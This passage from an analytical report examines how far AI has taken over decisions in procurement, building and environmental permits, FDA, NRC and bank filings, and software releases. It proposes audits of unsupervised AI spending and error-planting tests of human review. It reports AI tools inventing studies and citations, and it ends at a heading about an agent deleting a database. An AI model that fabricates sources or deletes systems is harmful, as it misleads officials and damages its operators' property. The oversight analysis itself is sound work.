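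Agents' share of purchasing could be much larger when measured by number of contracts than by money. Suppose agents on a platform run 15,000 events a month with an average value of $2,000, while people run 1,700 with an average value of $500,000. The agents run about 90 percent of the events but handle only $30 million of the $880 million, or 3.4 percent. The average values are invented, but the numbers of events are close to Keelvar's. If people approved some of the agents' awards, the 3.4 percent would overstate how much had been handed over.

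Measuring unsupervised AI spending, as Kulveit and colleagues propose, would provide this figure for the whole economy. Companies already have most of the data, since their purchasing software normally records who approved each order and when. An independent auditor could collect these records from a few hundred companies every year and publish the totals by sector and contract size. The auditor should follow the same companies over time, because new customers on a platform like Keelvar could change the average even if no company changed its rules.

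The auditor should also separate contracts that a professional buyer used to negotiate from those that nobody negotiated. If agents take over only the second kind, the unsupervised share might rise to 5 percent of spending and then level off, which would fit the view that people keep the important decisions. If the share passed 20 percent and included contracts worth more than $1 million, authority would clearly have moved to agents, although the auditor would still have to find out whether competition was the reason.

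Even if the unsupervised share is low, people may be approving contracts without properly reviewing them, so the auditor should also use the approval times in the same records to estimate how long each approver spent on a contract.

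## Permits: AI on the side of the applicant and of the reviewer

A company can let an agent spend its money, but it still needs a public authority's consent to build. Applicants now use AI to prepare their application documents, and officials use it to check them and draft reviews. In most places an official still decides. The clearest exceptions are permits for small standard jobs, such as rooftop solar panels in Bakersfield, California, where software issues the permit by applying fixed rules.

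### How a building permit proceeds

Suppose a family in Seattle wants to build a cottage in its back garden. An architect draws the plans and submits them with the forms. City staff first screen the application to check that every required document is there and complete. Several teams then compare the design with the land use and building codes. At either stage the staff can return the application with a list of corrections, which the architect has to make before resubmitting. Once every team approves, the family pays the fees and the city issues the permit.

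A typical application for a small residential building goes through 2.6 rounds of intake screening and 3.7 rounds of plan review, according to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*. Each round takes about a month.

AI could help an architect find mistakes before submitting an application, or help a reviewer find them afterwards. Neither use changes who grants the permit. That would change only if the city accepted the software's result in place of a reviewer's.

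### Seattle's test of CivCheck

CivCheck, a program that checks building permit applications, uses AI to turn plans and forms into structured data, then applies fixed rules to that data. For example, the AI might read a building's height from a drawing, and a rule would compare that height with the legal limit.

Seattle tested CivCheck from March to October 2025 and published the results in June 2026. CivCheck's employees ran real applications through the program, and the city's reviewers compared its findings with their own. Applicants did not use the program, and no permit depended on its findings.

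To test how well CivCheck checks applications for completeness, the city chose 29 applications that its staff had already screened. The staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending them back. CivCheck had rules for 55 of those reasons and found 48, which is 87 percent of the 55 and 53 percent of all 90.

CivCheck also flagged four applications for lacking a terrain survey that the staff had decided not to require. One site had steep slopes, which normally make a survey compulsory, but a survey would have been pointless because all the work was inside an existing basement. The staff waived it after asking the city's geotechnical team.

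CivCheck made 1,262 code-compliance checks on 57 applications that were still under review. It agreed with the reviewers on 92 percent of the checks. In 6.4 percent, it passed something that a reviewer wanted corrected, which comes to about 81 missed corrections, or 1.4 per application.

The 92 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most parts of a design comply with the rules and a program can agree with the reviewer by passing them. If 10 in every 100 checks concerned a real fault and the program missed 6.4 of those, it would have caught only about a third of the faults.

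### Why coverage mattered as much as accuracy

A single uncaught mistake can send an application back for another month. The 29 applications had about three mistakes each. If CivCheck had a 53 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others, its chance of catching all three would be

0.53³ ≈ 0.15

If CivCheck had rules for every kind of mistake and the same 87 percent accuracy, the chance would rise to about 66 percent. These figures are rough, because real mistakes probably cluster in careless applications, but they show why the city cared so much about how many rules CivCheck could apply.

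Seattle modelled the time savings from past applications rather than measuring them, and assumed that applicants would fix everything CivCheck found. With the rules used in the test, the median intake screening time would fall from 54.5 days to 29. If CivCheck could check everything the intake staff check, it would fall to 8. Plan review would fall from 161 days to 146, or to 117 if the program eliminated a whole round. An average of six teams review the plans in parallel, so speeding up one team doesn't help an applicant who is waiting for another.

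These estimates are well below the early promises. In 2025 the mayor's office said the program could cut review cycles by 50 percent or more, according to GeekWire's *Seattle to deploy AI to speed up housing*. In the city's model, the total time for the two stages falls by about 19 percent with the rules in the test and 42 percent in the more optimistic case, and the number of review rounds falls by almost the same proportions. Clariti's *How Seattle is Using AI*, a page by the company that now owns CivCheck, advertises a projected saving of 81 days per permit at intake, although the median intake in the city's sample took only 54.5 days.

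Seattle has not fully adopted the program, partly because its rules are hard to turn into clear logic. Staff sometimes struggled to define which projects needed which documents. The city could simplify some requirements, but only to a point, because building codes protect lives. Structural reviewers were more sceptical than others that AI could assess complex engineering. Applicants worried that a program with gaps would add another hurdle before the same human review.

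A full launch would also need a full-time manager, a new security review and money the city has yet to secure. In the City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, the staff who ran the test recommend another pilot, limited to checking whether applications are complete. Applicants could choose whether to use CivCheck, and their applications would go through the normal review afterwards.

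### What other cities have gained

Honolulu has used CivCheck on live applications. Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* reports that, for one- and two-family homes, the average number of review rounds fell from 3.4 to 1.4 and the average time an applicant spent in the process fell from 73 days to 32.5. Applications that had gone through CivCheck needed 7.7 corrections on average, compared with 23.5 for the others.

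These figures come from the city and the vendor, and applicants who used the program may have been more careful to begin with. Honolulu also replaced its decades-old permit system around the same time. The news site Honolulu Civil Beat found that the median wait for a new building permit had fallen by 40 percent, to 2.5 months. The improvement is probably real, but AI may account for only part of it, and nobody has measured CivCheck's contribution separately.

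In Los Angeles, contractors rebuilding homes after the 2025 wildfires can use Archistar, a program that checks a house design against zoning and building rules before the owner submits it. Its founder, Ben Coorey, told Lorinc (*AI is shaking up local permitting processes*) that it can check anything objective and measurable, but subjective questions are still best left to officials. Lorinc gives no figure for the time saved in Los Angeles.

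Stateline cites a 2026 study of apartment buildings in Los Angeles, which estimated that approving projects 25 percent faster could have increased the rate of housing production by almost 24 percent. The estimate applies to faster approval by any means, not only AI, but it helps explain why mayors want AI permitting programs.

Denver has signed a five-year contract worth about $4.6 million for an AI system to guide applicants. The city accepts only about 37 percent of applications in the first round and aims to reach 80 percent. One council member voted against the contract, saying that local architects and developers doubted whether AI could handle the zoning code. Toronto is also using CivCheck to flag mistakes in first applications (Nichols, 2026, *How Toronto is using Clariti’s AI to speed up building permit approvals*). Everett, near Seattle, expanded its own pilot in November (Seattle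 DJC, 2026, *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits*).

Honolulu's planning director told the vendor from the start that the city did not want to replace staff. She also estimated that applicants account for at least half of the time a permit takes. A program that improves applications could therefore save months without taking authority from officials.

### Instant permits in Bakersfield

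Bakersfield went further and, since July 2025, has let a program from Symbium issue permits for rooftop solar panels, electrical panel upgrades, home chargers for electric cars, and new roofs. An employee used to spend 30 minutes to an hour on each application, and applicants waited a day or two for an answer they now get immediately.

This is the fourth level of handover, but Symbium leaves almost no judgement to the software. Its founders translated the regulations into computer code that always gives the same answer to the same facts. Like the temperature limit that shuts down a battery, the program applies a decision people made earlier.

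Bakersfield's development director, Phil Burns, told Lorinc that the system has "no human error". But people can still make mistakes when they write the rules. A tired employee might approve one unsafe roof, whereas a wrong number in the code could cause the system to approve every roof of that type until somebody notices. The city can guard against this by checking a sample of permits and inspecting the finished work.

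State law caused much of the change. A 2022 California law required cities to streamline solar permits. The state has also limited how long officials may take over housing applications and removed much of their discretion over backyard cottages. Once officials must approve any application that meets a list of written conditions, a program can do most of the remaining work.

Bakersfield and Symbium now want to automate permits for cottages, which take three to four months. They plan to begin with the city's set of generic plans. A person would judge each generic plan once, and software would then approve the copies.

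### How a US environmental review proceeds

A large project may need a federal environmental review as well as a building permit. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a review when a federal agency builds something, pays for it or has to permit it. For example, a private developer who fills in a small wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and that permit triggers the review. NEPA requires the agency to study the effects before it decides, but doesn't require it to choose the least harmful option.

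There are three levels of review:

1. A categorical exclusion covers kinds of action that normally have no significant effect. The agency confirms that the project belongs to one of these categories.
2. An environmental assessment is a shorter study for projects whose effects are uncertain or probably minor.
3. An environmental impact statement is a full study for projects likely to have significant effects. It explains why the project is needed, compares alternatives, describes the present environment and predicts what each alternative would do to it.

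For an impact statement, the agency also has to consult the public. After the agency decides, opponents can ask a court to overturn the decision. Environmental reviews take more than four years on average, and a lawsuit takes a median of 18 months more, even if the opponents lose (Liscow, 2025, *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*).

An applicant can use AI to prepare studies and forms. An agency can use it to find earlier reviews, choose the level of review, draft the text and sort public comments. The choice of level matters a great deal because it determines how closely anyone will look at the project.

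### PermitAI and the drafting benchmark

PermitAI, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is a set of AI tools for environmental reviews. It began as a project to collect past reviews, most of which were scattered among agencies. Its search tool now covers more than 140,000 documents, and another tool helps with public comments, according to the laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026).

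The laboratory and OpenAI built a test of whether AI agents can draft parts of an impact statement. In *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues describe 102 tasks that 19 experts took from published statements. For each task, the agent received a project description, detailed instructions about what to cover and a set of reference documents, six on average. It had to use the documents to write a section, typically of about 1,300 words. The agents were software-writing systems that can also open and search files and revise their own work.

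Three AI models graded the drafts from 1 to 5. A 3 meant partly correct and a 4 meant mostly correct with minor omissions. Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 3.75, OpenAI's Codex 3.27 and Google's Gemini CLI 2.90. Drafts took 8 to 14 minutes on average. The experts also graded drafts for 25 of the tasks and gave Claude Code 4.10, but they saw only the best of each agent's five attempts.

Claude Code's drafts scored 4.54 for clarity but only 3.47 for accuracy, which is dangerous because an official in a hurry could trust a clear draft and miss its errors. The experts found vague facts, data in the wrong place and incorrect citations. These were 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better. But the test also left out some of the hardest work, because the experts had already chosen the sources and decided what each section should cover.

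OpenAI (2026) reports that the experts estimated agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time. In the earlier example of a four-year review with 9.6 months of drafting, that would save about six weeks. OpenAI nevertheless expects average approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall "from months to weeks", which faster drafting alone could not achieve.

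### Measured savings and promised ones

In June 2026, the US government announced about $14 million for AI at three agencies that issue permits. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which helps to extend broadband, would use its system to draft standard passages and help staff decide which level of review a project needs. It estimates that the system could shorten an environmental assessment by 3 to 60 days and cut the cost by up to half. The Army Corps of Engineers hopes to save 42,000 working hours a year, the work of 21 full-time employees. These figures come from an interview with Emily Domenech, the head of the federal permitting council, in Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026).

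| Case | Saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Honolulu, CivCheck | From 73 to 32.5 days in the process | City and vendor records, with other changes at the same time |
| Bakersfield, Symbium | 30 to 60 minutes of staff time and a day or two of waiting | A city official's account of a working system |
| Seattle, CivCheck | Intake from 54.5 days to 29, or to 8 with full coverage | A model based on past applications |
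| DraftNEPABench | Up to about 15% of drafting time | Experts' estimate |
| NTIA | 3 to 60 days per assessment | Agency's forecast |
| Army Corps | 42,000 hours a year | Agency's forecast |

The observed savings all come from local building permits. The figures for federal environmental review are estimates of what AI could save. NTIA's range runs from three days, which would hardly matter to a broadband company, to 60 days, which might save a construction season.

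If federal reviews do get faster, AI may get credit for the effects of rule changes, some of which take people out of the process without AI. According to *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI*, the Interior Department has relaxed its procedures, and its land agency has stopped putting some draft impact statements out for public comment, which had been standard practice for 46 years.

### The cost of guarding against lawsuits

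The law professor Nicholas Bagley (2026), in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, concludes that most of the cost of federal permitting comes from the precautions agencies and developers take against losing in court. An agency can always study another alternative or consult another expert, and because it cannot know which omission a judge will object to, it studies more than it otherwise would. Bagley also finds that nobody can yet reliably estimate the total cost, partly because permitting deters developers from proposing some projects at all.

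If Bagley is right, cheaper drafting might save little, because an agency that can analyse an alternative at half the cost may decide to analyse twice as many. But an agent could also compare a draft with every review that a court has overturned and point out where it has the same weaknesses. That might reduce the risk of losing in court, provided judges trust the result.

AI could also increase the risk. Counting only delay, a tool that saves t days is worth using as long as it raises the chance of a lawsuit by less than

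t / L

where L is the length of a lawsuit. With L at 18 months, or about 548 days, a tool that saves 60 days breaks even if it makes a lawsuit 11 percentage points more likely. A tool that saves three days breaks even at about half a percentage point. Losing a case can also slow an agency's later work. In a study of energy projects, the economist Yifei Liu estimates that a history of litigation lengthens permit reviews by 21 days on average, and by 206 days after rulings against the agency.

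Most federal actions never get a long review. Of 31,508 energy-related reviews, 91 percent were categorical exclusions, according to Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers*. An agent that writes assessments and impact statements could help with only the remaining 2,800 or so, but these are disproportionately important because they include many of the largest projects.

Congress may soon add to the pressure. The Senate has passed a bill that sets a deadline for nearly every stage of a NEPA review. If a missed deadline goes unmet for too long, the head of a key permitting agency would be barred from travelling more than 25 miles from headquarters, even if a staff shortage caused the delay, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026). As of 30 November, the House had not voted on the bill. Bagley expects time limits to achieve little, because they leave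 the threat of a lawsuit in place. But understaffed officials facing a deadline would have a strong reason to accept an AI draft without reading it closely.

### Objections and applications written with AI

People who oppose a project can also use AI. According to *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025), a paper on software for sorting public comments, agencies receive a growing number of comments, and some people now write theirs with generative AI.

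Suppose 40 neighbours write to the town about the factory's battery and an official spends 15 minutes on each letter. That takes 10 hours. If AI makes writing easier and 400 people write, it takes 100 hours. In the past, many of those letters might have been copies of one template, which the official could answer once. AI can give each letter a different argument, and the official then has to find out which arguments have merit.

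A neighbour who could never have read a 300-page fire analysis might use AI to find a real flaw in it. Software that sorts comments could help the permitting official keep up with objections, but if it misreads or drops a valid one, the objector has a reason to sue and everyone else has a reason to stop commenting. The two sides could also keep adding automated arguments and replies without improving the decision.

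Applicants are taking over some of the agencies' writing. Acharya and colleagues note that federal staff or their contractors used to prepare most impact statements, but many agencies are now setting up procedures to review statements that developers prepare. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to extend PermitAI's search tools to companies and the public. Wider access to past reviews should improve applications, but a developer and an agency that rely on the same model may miss the same problems.

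### Errors in official documents

The best-known mistakes come from other kinds of government documents. *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (Techdirt, September 2026) reports a ruling against the US health department over its invitations to apply for grants. The scientists' blog Southern Fried Science describes a major public health report that cited nonexistent studies, and a consultancy that had to refund part of its fee after a government found invented quotations and sources in its work.

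A study invented by AI could be especially damaging in an environmental review, because opponents search these documents for anything that might persuade a judge. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn regulations that agencies wrote with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). In *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond also expects project opponents to exploit concerns about AI. The firm notes that an Interior Department order on AI calls for keeping a "human in the loop".

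Domenech is less worried, because the federal tools do not replace the officials who authorise permits. Keeping those officials addresses the complaint that a machine made the decision, but it does not help an official who signed a review containing a false citation.

Environmental professionals disagree about how much AI should write. Slides from a 2026 conference of their national association, NAEP, advise against using AI to draft full NEPA sections, which is almost exactly what DraftNEPABench tests. They also advise against using any output that practitioners cannot explain, verify and defend in public. According to the slides, practitioners will write less and spend more time looking for errors.

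### Permits that no person decides

Software has clearly taken over four kinds of permit in Bakersfield. They cover small, standard jobs whose conditions were precise enough to turn into code. CivCheck and Archistar help people submit better applications, and the federal tools help staff write and check reviews, but officials still grant the permits. Officials also still make the decisions on complex projects, although software has begun to do some of the work.

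The next step would be for a city to let software approve a cottage that an architect designed from scratch, a much bigger change than letting it approve copies of a generic plan. Seattle could also give software some authority by letting applications that pass CivCheck skip the human intake screening. That would be reasonable if CivCheck first caught nearly all the mistakes the staff catch, including the 35 it had no rules for.

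Federal agencies are most likely to hand over categorical exclusions to AI, since these reviews are short and numerous. If agencies let software confirm them without an official, people could have no part in about nine in ten energy-related reviews while still deciding on most of the large projects. The share of reviews that were automated would then greatly exaggerate how much control had passed to AI. A more important sign would be an agency letting software choose between an assessment and a full impact statement, because a wrong choice could spare a damaging project the closest scrutiny.

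Agencies could also lose control of permit decisions while their officials continue to sign the permits. An agency could check for this by planting errors in AI drafts, as a firm could do with a purchasing agent's proposals. If officials miss most of the errors, the software is in effect making the decisions.

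## Filings with drug, nuclear and financial regulators

Drug companies and reactor developers now use AI to help write their applications, and regulators have begun using AI to read them. People still decide whether a drug goes on sale or a reactor starts up. In banking, software has filed some routine reports for years without anyone approving each one, but those reports follow fixed rules and need little judgement.

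### What goes into a drug application

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application. It contains the results of laboratory and animal studies, an account of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it. If the trials succeed, the company files a much larger application to sell the drug, and this time it has to wait for approval.

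Both applications put summaries above the full study reports. Companies now use AI to draft the summaries of animal and laboratory work. They also use it for clinical study reports, each of which describes one trial in patients, including the side effects.

Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, tested the drafting platform AutoIND on two applications that the drug company Takeda had already filed. For the first, the platform turned 61 study reports (18,870 pages) into a complete draft of the summaries in 3.7 hours. The second took 2.6 hours. Takeda's writers estimated that a person would have needed about 100 hours for each, but nobody had timed the original work. Some of the authors work for Weave, the company behind the platform.

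An experienced regulatory writer gave the drafts 70 and 78 percent. The drafts scored above 89 percent for correctness but very badly for emphasis. The toxicology summary in the first application, which a reviewer would check for signs that the drug might injure people, got 6.7 percent because the software tended to describe methods at length and give too little weight to the findings.

Eser and colleagues report no critical regulatory errors, but this seems inconsistent with their own results. They count leaving out a mandatory analysis of the doses prepared for the animals as a critical error, and every draft left it out. Another of their examples is misattributing the highest dose that caused no harm, and the software assigned such doses to test-tube studies, where the term does not apply. They conclude that expert writers still have to finish the drafts, but give no figure for how long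 that takes.

### Five minutes, 80 hours, eight weeks

McKinsey, a consultancy, reports that a drafting tool it built with the drug company Merck cut the time needed to produce a first draft of a clinical study report, fully reviewed by people, from 180 hours to 80, with half as many errors. The tool writes the report in about five minutes, so almost all of the 80 hours must go on preparing the material and checking the text. This is the first level of handover, and medical writers do the checking.

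The gain shrinks further when more of the process is counted. McKinsey's *Unlocking peak operational performance in clinical development with artificial intelligence* estimates the time for a whole report, and the last row of the table shows the gain if nothing else in a ten-year development programme changes.

| What is timed | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of a study report, reviewed by people | 180 hours | 80 hours |
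| Complete study report | 8 to 14 weeks | 5 to 8 weeks |
| Development of the drug | about 520 weeks | about 514 to 517 weeks |

Saving three to six weeks shortens a ten-year process by about 1 percent. The actual reduction may be smaller, since usually only the last report before filing holds up the application, and companies can write the earlier ones while other trials continue. But McKinsey values the time at $15 million to $30 million per drug, so companies have a good commercial reason to automate the drafting even though patients would barely notice the difference.

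Some companies report much larger time savings. *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, a customer story from Anthropic, which supplies the model, reports that documentation time fell from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. That probably compares the complete process with only the time the software takes to write. Applied Clinical Trials (2025) warned that authoring teams may scrutinize AI drafts "for weeks or months" if a company automates its writing without first deciding what its reports should leave out.

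In January 2026, thirteen drugmakers and biotech companies told Reuters that AI was saving them weeks on finding trial participants and sites and on drafting regulatory documents, according to Aaj TV's *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* (2026). Faster recruitment might matter more than faster drafting, because a trial cannot finish until it has enough patients. After enrollment, though, a drug that people take for a year still needs a year of observation.

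The Danish company Genmab plans to use agents to automate the analysis of trial data as well as the tables and reports, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI Reshapes Drug Development Workflows, But Breakthrough Molecules Still Elusive*. An agent has little discretion if it follows a statistical plan that people fixed before the trial. But if it could choose which patients to leave out of an analysis, it could change whether the drug appears to work.

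### Elsa, the FDA's assistant

The FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, in June 2025. Reviewers can use it to search and summarise applications, compare documents and draft text. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that Elsa carried a notice that human experts must make all regulatory decisions and take all enforcement actions, and that users should verify its answers.

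Accounts of Elsa's accuracy conflict. One reviewer who had it answer questions about uploaded test reports told Al-Faruque that it made only two minor mistakes. The following month, three employees told CNN that it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one said, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. The agency's head of AI conceded that Elsa could hallucinate, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. The first reviewer had limited Elsa to uploaded documents, which may explain much of the difference.

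These reports describe errors that employees caught, and do not establish that an invented study ever affected a decision on a drug. The evidence of benefit is just as weak. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, quoted one reviewer who said that a task that had taken two to three days now took six minutes.

In December 2025, the FDA gave all its employees access to AI agents for multi-step tasks. The agency listed uses including reviews of products before they go on sale, checks on those reviews, inspections and meeting management. Staff could choose whether to use the agents. In May 2026, the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which lets employees build their own agents and generate documents, and began connecting it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. The FDA said human experts verify all the inputs, the analysis and the use of the output.

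The FDA has too few people for that much verification. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them the next month. Athni (2026) warns in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that the remaining staff may be unable to check Elsa's output consistently, and that a mistake in a shared platform can spread from one part of a review to the next. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026.

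Officials say that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information. Suppose a review takes 100 hours and Elsa makes the gathering five times faster. The review then takes

50 + 50/5 = 60 hours

The drug would not necessarily reach patients sooner. The FDA works towards target dates, typically ten months after it accepts the filing for a standard application. A reviewer who saves 40 hours may spend them on a harder question or on a missing colleague's work, which would still be a benefit.

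### What the reviewer never sees

Judging evidence is harder to delegate than gathering it. Steven Musser, an FDA official responsible for food research, said at a 2026 conference that an AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without assessing the quality of the studies. The three might be the only careful ones. Turow (2026) adds in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* that the answers can change from one query to the next.

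The 30-day rule for new trials makes omissions especially dangerous, because a trial can start without a reviewer approving anything. Suppose a company's software buries signs of liver damage on page 40 of an overlong summary, and the FDA's software then leaves them out when it condenses that summary to two pages. The reviewer still makes the decision, but has seen only what the two programs kept in the summary. Seeing no reason to object, the reviewer lets the 30 days run out, and the trial starts.

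According to Turow, companies already run their submissions through AI before filing to find what the FDA's tools might flag. This should catch honest mistakes, but it could also teach companies how to write for the FDA's software, much as people write web pages to rank well in search results. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who now works for a company that runs trials, wants the agency to disclose more about how it uses AI so that applicants can prepare files that suit both the human reviewer and the AI assistant. The agency would have to weigh that against the risk that applicants exploit what they learn.

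At the FDA, AI comes closest to making a decision in facility inspections, rather than in drug review. In a pilot that began in May 2026, AI helps determine which facilities get a shorter, one-day inspection by identifying those that are low-risk. The agency also uses AI in connection with warning letters about drug advertising, though people send the letters.

On drug applications, FDA staff are at the first and second levels. In April 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Congress that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers used AI tools. The next month, agency officials said that AI made no regulatory decisions, but they would not rule this out for the future, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. Fakhouri told BioPharma Dive that she also did not believe staff used Elsa for final decisions (*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, 2026).

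By then Makary and the agency's head of AI had both left. The FDA got another acting commissioner on 1 December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The departures could slow AI adoption, but they also make it less clear who would stop a careless use of it.

### Licensing a reactor

A developer who wants to build a nuclear reactor in the United States applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The main document is a safety analysis report, which describes the site and the design, works through possible accidents, and explains why the plant would keep people safe in each. The developer also submits an environmental report and plans for emergencies, security and quality control. On the traditional route, the developer needs a permit to build the plant and later a licence to run it. The NRC's staff question the developer and write their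 own safety evaluation before the commission decides.

These filings are very long. When the developer NuScale asked the NRC to certify a small reactor design, its application ran to about 12,000 pages, with about two million more pages of supporting documents. NRC staff took about three and a half years to complete their safety evaluation.

Much of this text repeats or rearranges existing material, so it suits AI. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, announced that it would use a Microsoft system to assemble engineering and safety reports for licence applications. The system compiles documents from existing data for people to check and refine, but does not carry out the safety analysis. The reactor designer Westinghouse has trained a model on its own nuclear documents. The startup Atomic Canyon worked with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on models that search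 the NRC's large public archive.

These tools draft and search, so developers are at the first level. The NRC has been more cautious than the FDA. In 2024, NRC staff gave the commissioners a list of possible uses for AI in the agency's own work, mostly finding and handling information. The commission's engineers still make the safety findings.

An AI system can find every earlier analysis of a pump and put the right paragraphs into the right chapter, but the developer still needs irradiation tests to show how a new fuel behaves and boreholes to show what lies under the site. The developer cannot fill in the results section until those tests are finished, however good the rest of the draft is. Drafting tools should help most with designs that the NRC has already approved once, where a second application differs mainly in its site.

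### Eighteen months to decide

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to set firm deadlines. The commission would have at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. To enforce the deadlines, the order called for caps on the hourly fees the NRC can recover from applicants, so a late review would cost the agency money.

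The NRC's staff read 12,000 pages in three and a half years, or about 290 a month. To read as many in 18 months, they would have to read about 670 a month. The NRC could hire more engineers, ask fewer questions or let AI do some of the reading. AI is likely to be the cheapest option, and the pressure to use it comes from the president, since the NRC has no rival that could take its applicants.

Developers' use of AI may increase the time pressure on reviewers. A developer that used to take a month to answer a question from the NRC could send 200 pages the next morning. Any remaining delay would then come entirely from the engineers who have to read the answer, and they would have the least time when they most needed to judge whether it was true.

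A deadline does not force the NRC to approve an application, however. Unlike the start of a drug trial, a reactor permit requires a positive finding, and engineers who run out of time can recommend refusal. This gives the developer a reason to submit a sound application and be patient. The strength of this protection in practice depends on whether the commission is willing to refuse a project that the president wants.

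The review of TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, shows that the NRC can work much faster. The staff completed their safety evaluation in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the commission authorised construction in March 2026. TerraPower had filed its application in March 2024, more than a year before Idaho's announcement, so Microsoft's tool cannot explain the result. Management attention and an early start to discussions are more likely causes. The nine months saved are also a modest part of a project that TerraPower expects to finish in about 2030.

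### Two reports from the same bank

US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 since the 1970s. Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $7,000 in cash in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon. The bank's software adds up the deposits and, because the total exceeds the threshold, fills in a form with the customer's details and sends it to the Treasury's financial crimes office. A bank can let this run without a person approving each report, which is the fourth level of handover. The Treasury's office does not have to approve the report either. The process doesn't need AI, because the law sets the test and the bank already has the data.

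A suspicious activity report is much harder to automate. If the same owner deposits $9,500 every Friday, the software may raise an alert. An analyst then has to find out whether the owner is avoiding the threshold or simply runs a busy restaurant. If the bank thinks the pattern is suspicious, it normally has 30 days from detecting it to file a report that explains why. AI can rank the alerts, collect the transactions and draft the explanation, so this is the first or second level. The analyst or a manager decides whether to file.

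AI may help more with suspicious activity reports than with drug or reactor applications, because it can detect the activity as well as write about it. In 2023, Google reported that its system had found two to four times as much suspicious activity at the bank HSBC as the older method had, with over 60 percent fewer alerts. Google sells the system, and more detections do not necessarily lead to more convictions. US banks file several million suspicious activity reports a year. If better drafting doubles that number, investigators will have twice as many to read and no more time to follow them up.

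The best evidence of harm involves ordinary software. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to failures in its controls on money laundering. According to the US Justice Department, the bank's automated monitoring had left out 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, over roughly six years. Analysts could have read every alert carefully and still missed most of the suspicious transactions. People chose those gaps, partly to hold down costs, but an AI system that learned which alerts to suppress could create similar gaps without anyone intending to.

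### A file that nobody opens

The clearest sign that AI had taken over a decision, and not only a document, would be an FDA policy letting software clear filings that used to require a reviewer's judgement, without any employee opening them. The agency would probably start with small changes to approved drugs, such as a new supplier of an inactive ingredient, rather than with a new cancer drug. The software would compare the test results with written limits and issue the approval. If every limit were a fixed number, this would resemble the solar permits in Bakersfield. But if the software had to judge whether an unusual impurity was dangerous, and the company could ship the drug based on that judgement, the FDA would have handed a safety decision to AI.

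## Putting systems into service and keeping them running

In many software companies, a program decides when a change is ready for customers and releases it without waiting for anyone's approval. People have handed more of the decisions to programs here than in purchasing or permitting, mainly because a company can usually undo a bad release within minutes. Some companies have put human checks back after failures, but in the best-documented case the checks were a 90-day measure.

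### From finished code to a live service

Suppose an online shop wants to change how it calculates delivery charges. An engineer or an AI agent writes the new code, which then goes through up to five steps:

1. **Review.** A second engineer reads the change, looks for mistakes and approves it.
2. **Testing.** Software runs the new code on thousands of prepared orders and compares the charges with the right answers.
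3. **Staged release.** The shop uses the new version for 1 percent of its customers, then 10 percent, then everyone.
4. **Monitoring.** Software tracks errors, slow pages and the number of completed orders.
5. **Rollback.** If the figures get worse, the shop returns to the previous version.

Ordinary software has handled the last four steps for years by following fixed rules, such as stopping a release if the number of errors doubles. This is the fourth level of handover, but as with the solar permits in Bakersfield, the rules leave little to judgement. AI agents can do work that needs more judgement, such as writing the change, reviewing code that another agent wrote, and working out why errors have risen. If fixed rules then release the change, it can reach customers without any person having read it.

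The share of changes that nobody has read would therefore be the best measure of handover to AI agents in software, much as unsupervised spending is in purchasing.

Reviewers have more to read. NDTV reports that Amazon's engineers ship more code with AI's help, which has caused problems in the company's traditional review process. In a 2026 KPMG survey, 62 percent of American technology leaders said pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security (Goldstein, 2026, *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*).

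Staged release makes up for some weak reviewing, but it catches common faults much better than rare ones. If the first 1 percent of customers place 500 orders and a fault spoils one order in 1,000, the chance that it appears even once is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The shop would probably see nothing wrong and release the fault to everyone.

### The database that an agent deleted

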